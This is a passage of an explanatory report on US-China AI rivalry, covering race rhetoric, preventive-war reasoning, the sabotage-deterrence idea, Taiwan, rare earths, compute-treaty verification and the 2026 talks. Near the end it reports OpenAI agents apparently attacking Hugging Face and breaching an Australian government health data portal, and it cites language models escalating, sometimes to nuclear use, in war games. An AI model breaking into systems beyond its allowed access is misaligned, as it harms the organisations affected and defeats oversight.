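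Transformer also gives examples of people using talk of a race to seek government money and oppose safety rules. According to a New Yorker report it cites, Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill to require safety tests for powerful models warned that it would let China take the lead. A commentary in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, objects to the race metaphor because military AI has no finish line and AI knowledge spreads quickly to competitors.

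These commercial motives are a reason for suspicion, but the companies' claims can still be true. The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In its Five-Year Plan of March 2026, China promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The wording is cautious but goes further than the AI+ Initiative. Low spending may also be due more to a shortage of chips and capital than to a lack of interest. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke were writing in 2025, before the AI incidents of 2026 led heads of state to discuss powerful models.

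The race model also applies if China isn't aiming at AGI, as long as a rival is close behind, dislikes losing and can gain speed by taking fewer precautions. Chinese companies that want customers could meet these conditions without any plan from Beijing. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers and writes about AI risk, expects China to have a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos within months of the original. The safety of Chinese models would then be important whatever their developers' aims were.

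Ó hÉigeartaigh's objection is strongest against the claim that the United States can't safely slow down because the Chinese state is making an all-out effort to win the race. If that claim is wrong, American developers are giving up precautions they have time to take. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a similar mistake from the 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union would have hundreds as early as 1959. When Washington learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The United States kept building and had more than 1,000 by 1965.

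A mistaken belief in a race can also lead to a real one, because Chinese officials read American documents. In the summer of 2025, the White House published an AI plan that begins by declaring a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai at the time, where a Chinese participant said this opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

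## Could a race for computing power lead to war, and could an agreement limit it?

A government that sees its rival's plans as hostile may go beyond dropping safety measures and build up its forces, sabotage the rival's data centres or attack before it falls too far behind. No war has started over computing power, so most of the evidence about these dangers comes from older technologies.

### Defence that looks like attack

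In a security dilemma, one state acts to protect itself, another sees this as a threat and responds, and both end up less safe even if neither wanted a fight. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the danger is greatest when attacking is easier than defending and when states can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. For example, a border fortress worries neighbouring states less than a tank division does, because the fortress can't move.

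A foreign government would find it even harder to tell whether a data centre is meant for attack or defence than to judge the purpose of a tank division. The same servers can search a country's own networks for flaws to fix or a rival's networks for flaws to exploit, and they may spend most of their time on commercial work such as recommending videos. American officials cite military-civil fusion as a reason to distrust Chinese buyers, but Chinese officials could make a similar argument about Anthropic, whose commercial model became part of the Pentagon's Maven system. It is still unclear whether AI makes attack easier than defence. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, but a defender with a better model may find it first.

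The chip controls fit this pattern. American officials describe them as protection, but in March 2023, five months after the controls began, Xi Jinping accused Western countries led by the United States of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. He meant much more than chips, so while there is good evidence of suspicion, there isn't good evidence of how much the controls added to it or whether it has brought war closer.

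Supporters of a large lead reply that a rival with no hope of winning won't start a fight. The early nuclear age only partly supports this claim. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs in June 1948, when the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The American monopoly didn't prevent the blockade, though it may help explain why Soviet forces didn't shoot down the aircraft that supplied the city.

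### When a declining state may fight

States sometimes go to war even though both sides would lose less by agreeing in advance to the war's likely outcome. James Fearon gave one explanation in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Robert Powell developed it in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). When power is shifting, the rising state can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing forces it to keep the promise.

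Suppose that two states each value the thing they are disputing at 1. The declining state would win a war today with probability p, but later only with probability p − Δ. War would cost it a, and would cost the rising state b. Fighting now is therefore worth p − a. If the declining state waits, the rising state can later expect 1 − (p − Δ) − b from a war and won't accept a deal worth less, which leaves at most p − Δ + b for the declining state. The declining state does better by fighting now if

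p − a > p − Δ + b, or Δ > a + b.

A declining state has a reason to attack only if the shift in power is larger than the two sides' combined losses from war. If p is 0.5 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, war now is worth 0.4 to the declining state. If power shifts by 0.1, waiting can bring it as much as 0.5, so it can wait. If power shifts by 0.3, waiting brings at most 0.3, so it has a reason to attack.

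When the shift is uncertain, the expected shift replaces Δ. Leaders who see a 40% chance that a rival's AI will cut their odds by 0.4 expect a shift of 0.16, which is less than the combined cost of 0.2. At a 60% chance, they expect 0.24, which is more. Nobody knows how far a lead in AI would change the odds in a real war.

Since Δ can't exceed 1, a war can't be worthwhile if the two states' combined losses would exceed the value of everything in dispute. That rules out a deliberate all-out nuclear war in almost every case, but not a cyber attack or a blockade, which would cause much smaller losses at first, though either could escalate.

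The condition doesn't contain p, so it depends on how much the balance is about to change, not on how far ahead the leader already is. A growing lead might give the weaker state a reason to attack, even though a large, steady one wouldn't. In this respect, a sliding scale that kept China one generation behind would be safer than the fixed ceiling of January 2026, under which the gap grows each time NVIDIA releases a faster chip. A lead can still deter an attack, because a stronger opponent can do more damage, which raises a.

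The most quoted precedent is Japan in 1941. That summer the United States cut off Japan's oil after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. Japan had stocks for roughly two years, and its leaders decided to attack before they ran low. But chips keep working after a cut-off, so China's leaders face no comparable deadline. As a counterexample, American officials discussed destroying China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964, but then let China test its first bomb. Preventive wars do happen, but the claim that AI could cause one rests on reasoning alone.

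### Sabotage as a form of deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They think no great power would let a rival build an AI far beyond human ability, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it. The threatened state could start with spying and covert cyber attacks that spoil training runs, then bomb data centres if those failed. Knowing this, neither side would rush to build such an AI. The three call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence, and believe that it already exists. To make it more stable, they want governments to build data centres away from cities and tell each other how they would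 respond to particular actions.

The proposal assumes that a state can notice a rival's dash in time and stop it, and that the rival will respond with restraint. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), doubt that states could see enough of each other's progress or agree on where the red line is. RAND researchers also questioned that year whether a state could reliably find and disable a rival's projects.

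The figures for American computing power support the critics. The United States has an estimated 27 million H100s' worth of computing power, so destroying a site with a million H100s' worth would remove less than 4% of it. The attack would also have to come before training ended, since the owner could copy a finished model's weights to another site. A rival might miss that deadline if it waited for proof, and might hit an ordinary commercial project if it didn't.

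States have sabotaged each other's technology before. The Stuxnet computer program, which press reports attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about a thousand uranium centrifuges in Iran around 2010 and probably delayed the country's nuclear programme by a year or less. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Saddam Hussein responded by starting a secret nuclear weapons programme. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, so these cases are weak evidence of how China or the United States would react.

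A clear lead could help American companies protect their data centres. But under MAIM, a lead that seems about to become decisive provokes an attack, so the defences would have to be ready before then. Wang still supports at least one of the proposal's premises. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports on a November 2026 essay in which Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that he found it hard to imagine people controlling an AI a thousand times smarter than they are.

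### Taiwan's chip factories

Some people believe Taiwan's chip industry protects it from invasion, an idea the journalist Craig Addison called the "silicon shield" in a 2001 book. A war would probably stop TSMC's production, so China would lose chips it needs. The United States would lose them too, which gives it a reason to defend the island.

The export controls weaken the first part of the shield. TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei in 2020, and in late 2024 it reportedly told Chinese customers that it would no longer make their most advanced AI chips. A war would now cut off most of America's new AI chips and a much smaller number of China's. If America's total computing power stopped growing while China's kept doubling every year, a compute ratio of 10 would fall to 5 after one year and 2.5 after two. In peacetime, at the growth rates used earlier, it would rise to 15 in the first year.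 This calculation overstates China's wartime growth, because much of its computing power comes from NVIDIA chips that are also made in Taiwan, and its own factories need foreign machines and parts. Even so, a war might improve China's relative position in AI.

But AI chips are only a small part of what China would lose in a war over Taiwan. China also buys large numbers of ordinary chips from Taiwan, which the controls don't cover. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war would cost the world about $10 trillion, and that in the first year output would fall by about 17% in China and about 7% in America. Leaders willing to accept such losses are unlikely to be deterred by losing some AI chips.

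There is no public evidence that the controls have made an invasion more likely. The leaders' summit in Beijing in May 2026 came more than three years after the controls began, and CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) found Xi's warnings about Taiwan largely consistent with earlier Chinese statements. It argues that China wanted to gain time, head off new tariffs and export controls, and get Washington to "manage" Taiwan's behaviour. If China wanted to gain time, it probably didn't expect its position to get much worse soon.

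A military lead would deter an invasion of Taiwan if it made one likely to fail, but whether it would fail depends at least as much on missiles, ships and submarines as on AI. TSMC's new factories in Arizona would help the United States endure a war over Taiwan, but they would also remove one of its reasons to prevent that war.

### Rare earths

China's rare-earth controls are the one route with hard evidence. The licence requirements it introduced in April 2025 quickly caused magnet shortages, and in May Ford had to close a Chicago car factory for about a week. The United States responded with new restrictions, including one on chip-design software. It lifted the software restriction in July as part of a deal to get magnets moving again. Howard Lutnick said the return of NVIDIA's H20 to the Chinese market was part of the same deal.

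Both governments tightened their trade restrictions further that autumn. On 29 September the United States extended its trade blacklist to firms at least half owned by companies already on it. Ten days later China announced export controls on more rare earth elements and on foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, they agreed to suspend the new measures for a year.

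So China got rid of one American restriction, won the suspension of another and probably helped to reverse the H20 ban. It didn't get the Blackwell chips or an end to the controls that began in 2022. It has also kept much of its leverage. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet from September 2026, which describes the two countries as still working to return shipments to "appropriate levels". Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026) quotes an unnamed source who accused China of adopting measures that "seek to deter lawful U.S. national security actions".

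That deterrence works only partly. In November 2026 the United States restricted renting chips abroad days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, during a trade truce due to run until 10 January 2027. Xi nonetheless described relations as generally stable, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) were less confident and saw the new curbs as one of several threats to the détente.

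The United States was far ahead in chips in 2025, and that didn't deter this kind of retaliation. But retaliation through trade may make war less likely by giving China a way to respond without force. The danger is that each side comes to expect a complete cut-off. Dale Copeland, a political scientist, argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2014) that such expectations matter more than the current level of trade, and Japan's fears about oil are one of his main cases.

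### Software in the chain of command

A race could also lead to war by accident. If each side fears the other can decide faster, both may hand more decisions to software, and an error could start fighting before anyone notices the error.

Warning systems do fail. In September 1983 Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. The evidence about AI is thinner. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models as leaders of invented countries. All five tended to escalate, sometimes without an obvious reason, and in rare cases a model chose nuclear weapons. The models are now old, and no real government would let one run its foreign policy alone, so the experiment shows a possible fault but not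 how often it would matter. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war.

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Their short statement had no means of enforcement. It also left out the steps before that decision, such as an AI system warning of an attack or recommending a response, although a president with ten minutes to decide and only one assessment to go on has limited control.

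Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a broader understanding between Trump and Xi, telling CNBC on 20 November 2026 that the two leaders had agreed in Shenzhen that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement after the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese account, in which Xi calls for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military operations. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained what counts as a major action or how anyone would monitor compliance.

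The word "involved" could mean very little. American forces in the war against Iran could reportedly process up to 5,000 targets a day. If 20 people were on duty around the clock, each target would get less than six minutes of one person's attention. Liao worries that commanders under pressure will follow the machine, and says the PLA wants AI partly so that it can act faster than its opponents.

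Bessent called the American technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A lead gives a country time for human checks, as it does for safety testing, but a mistake by its rival could also start a war.

### What the naval ratios achieved

Governments have limited an arms race by ratio before. In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, five powers agreed on how many tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) each could have.

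| Country | Capital ships allowed (tons) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

With a few exceptions, they also stopped building such ships for ten years, and they scrapped or cancelled dozens. Japan had wanted a ratio of 10 to 7 but accepted 10 to 6, partly because the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. The American negotiators held out for 10 to 6 because their codebreakers were reading Japan's instructions and knew Japan would give way.

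The treaty saved a lot of money, but it capped only the size of cruisers, at 10,000 tons, and not their number, so the powers competed in building them until a second treaty in 1930. Some also cheated, including Japan, which built cruisers well above their declared weight. Many Japanese officers resented their country's lower ratio. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it was leaving, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. Five years later Japan and the United States were at war. The ratios had restrained shipbuilding for about 14 years, but they hadn't resolved the conflict over Japan's aims in China and the Pacific.

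The proposed compute ratios described earlier are American export policy, so they don't need China's consent, but a treaty would. A ratio of 10 to 1 is far more unequal than any that Japan accepted. At the naval ratio of 5 to 3, if the United States had 27 million H100-equivalents, China could have about 16 million, six times its estimated total in April 2026. To get China to agree, the United States would probably have to allow it much more computing power or offer something else of value, as it did for Japan with the Pacific fortifications.

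In a more recent example, Trump again urged nuclear arms control talks among the United States, Russia and China in September 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods*. China has long refused to join such talks with the other two countries, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs.

A compute ratio would also be harder to maintain than a naval one. The treaty let navies replace a capital ship after 20 years, while an AI chip lasts perhaps three to six, so a few years of hidden production could overturn the balance. Competition would probably shift to better algorithms, which a cap on chips doesn't limit, much as it shifted to cruisers under the treaty.

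### What inspectors would have to check

Chips are harder to monitor than battleships, which rival navies could watch under construction. Chips are small and easy to move, and a computer that trains a model looks the same as one that runs it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore recommends tracking chips from the few factories that make them instead of searching for secret data centres. That report and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assess most of the methods below.

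| Method | What it would show | Ready now? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Declared chips are still in place | Yes, with access | Misses undeclared chips |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where each chip is | Only with better chip security | A state could fake the signal |
| Power and billing records | How heavily a site is working | Yes, roughly | Can't prove what the work is |
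| Slow links between groups of chips | The groups can't easily train a large model together | Close, with small changes | Needs constant physical monitoring |
| Counters inside chips | How many operations a chip performed | No | Years of development, tampering |

A location check measures how long a chip takes to reply to a server's request. The chip signs its reply with a secret digital key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. A cheat can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster, and servers in several cities can narrow down the area. If someone extracts the key, though, another computer can reply in the chip's place. NVIDIA's tracking software and the location-tracking bills in Congress are aimed mainly at smugglers, but checks under a treaty would have to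 withstand attempts by a whole state's engineers to defeat them.

Inspectors who know where the chips are would still need to check what they are being used for. A data centre could account for its chip-hours, and inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared jobs on computers that both sides trust, to rule out a forbidden training run. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 28 million chip-hours on H200s at full speed. A site with 100,000 H200s has about 877 million chip-hours a year, so inspectors would have to confirm about 97% of them to rule out a hidden run of that size. For a country with 2.7 million such chips, they would have to confirm 99.9%, unless the unverified chips were too scattered to work together.

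Limiting the speed of links between groups of chips would make it harder to combine scattered chips for training. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow one to the outside. If the outside link carried one gigabit per second, it could easily handle the text that users send and receive. But to train a model with a trillion weights jointly with other groups, the chips would have to send about 2,000 gigabytes of corrections at each step, which would take more than four hours. Developers are getting better at compressing this traffic and sending it less often, so the limit would have to tighten over time.

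Software can often recognise AI training from a site's power use and network traffic. Ansari cites a test with 95% accuracy, but the operators weren't trying to hide anything. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but its designers meant them for finding faults, and firmware can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions of such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, so if work began at the end of 2026, they would be in wide use between 2032 and 2034. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about a separate guard processor, which they think engineers could design and test in less than two years and then add to existing chips.

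Ansari finds that the methods a treaty needs most are the least developed. He suggests aiming for chips that reveal tampering, as International Atomic Energy Agency seals do, because no chip can be made secure against every state. He also warns that the opportunity may pass, because these methods are easiest to introduce while a few companies make nearly all the chips. The export controls may shorten that period by giving Huawei customers. An agreement would have to cover Huawei's chips too, and American companies have no say in how those are built.

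Sending people to count the chips is therefore the most practical method now, as well as the oldest. Inspectors could start at once if both governments let them in, but that is a lot to ask of both countries. The Chinese government left about 700 American export checks outstanding in 2001, and American companies fear the theft of their models' weights.

Scher and Thiergart note that the United States might not need an agreement for a while if strong chip controls and very good protection of model weights kept frontier AI under US regulation. In 2026, Chinese models were only about seven months behind, too close for the United States to rely on this approach.

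### The talks of 2026

The two governments' talks have been about incidents, not limits on computing power. Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation at their May summit in Beijing. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes the planned September meeting as the first US-China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. Biden officials had held one in Geneva in May 2024. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry confirmed on 24 September that the first session had taken place as part of trade consultations in the United States.

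During Xi's visit to Washington that week, the leaders agreed to hold another exchange by November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Trump's preferred term, while Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses "artificial intelligence". Both accounts mention an exchange of views on risks and benefits but not chips. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

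The incidents of July 2026 show how a US-China channel for reporting AI incidents could help. OpenAI took about a week after the attack on Hugging Face to establish that its own agents were probably responsible. If they had broken into a Chinese power company, Beijing might have spent that week believing it was under attack. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that an OpenAI agent did breach an Australian government health data portal. Paul Triolo told VOA that unauthorised access of this kind would be a likely reason to use the channel. He thinks both countries must first require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on, and that they will probably need technical staff to do this.

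A crisis channel also works only if someone answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel run by technical staff may be easier to keep open than one between ministers, because using it concedes less, but it hasn't yet been tested in a crisis.

In November Bessent said the dialogue in Shenzhen would cover sharing testing methods and a direct way to raise the alarm, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders then met for about an hour on 19 November. Published accounts of that meeting contain no new commitment on AI apart from the unwritten understanding on military decisions. At the same summit of Pacific countries, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the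 technology.

Chris McGuire, the former US official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. The United States is ahead and has little wish to stop, while China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, a wider gap might make China more willing to negotiate, but it would also give the United States less reason to offer anything.
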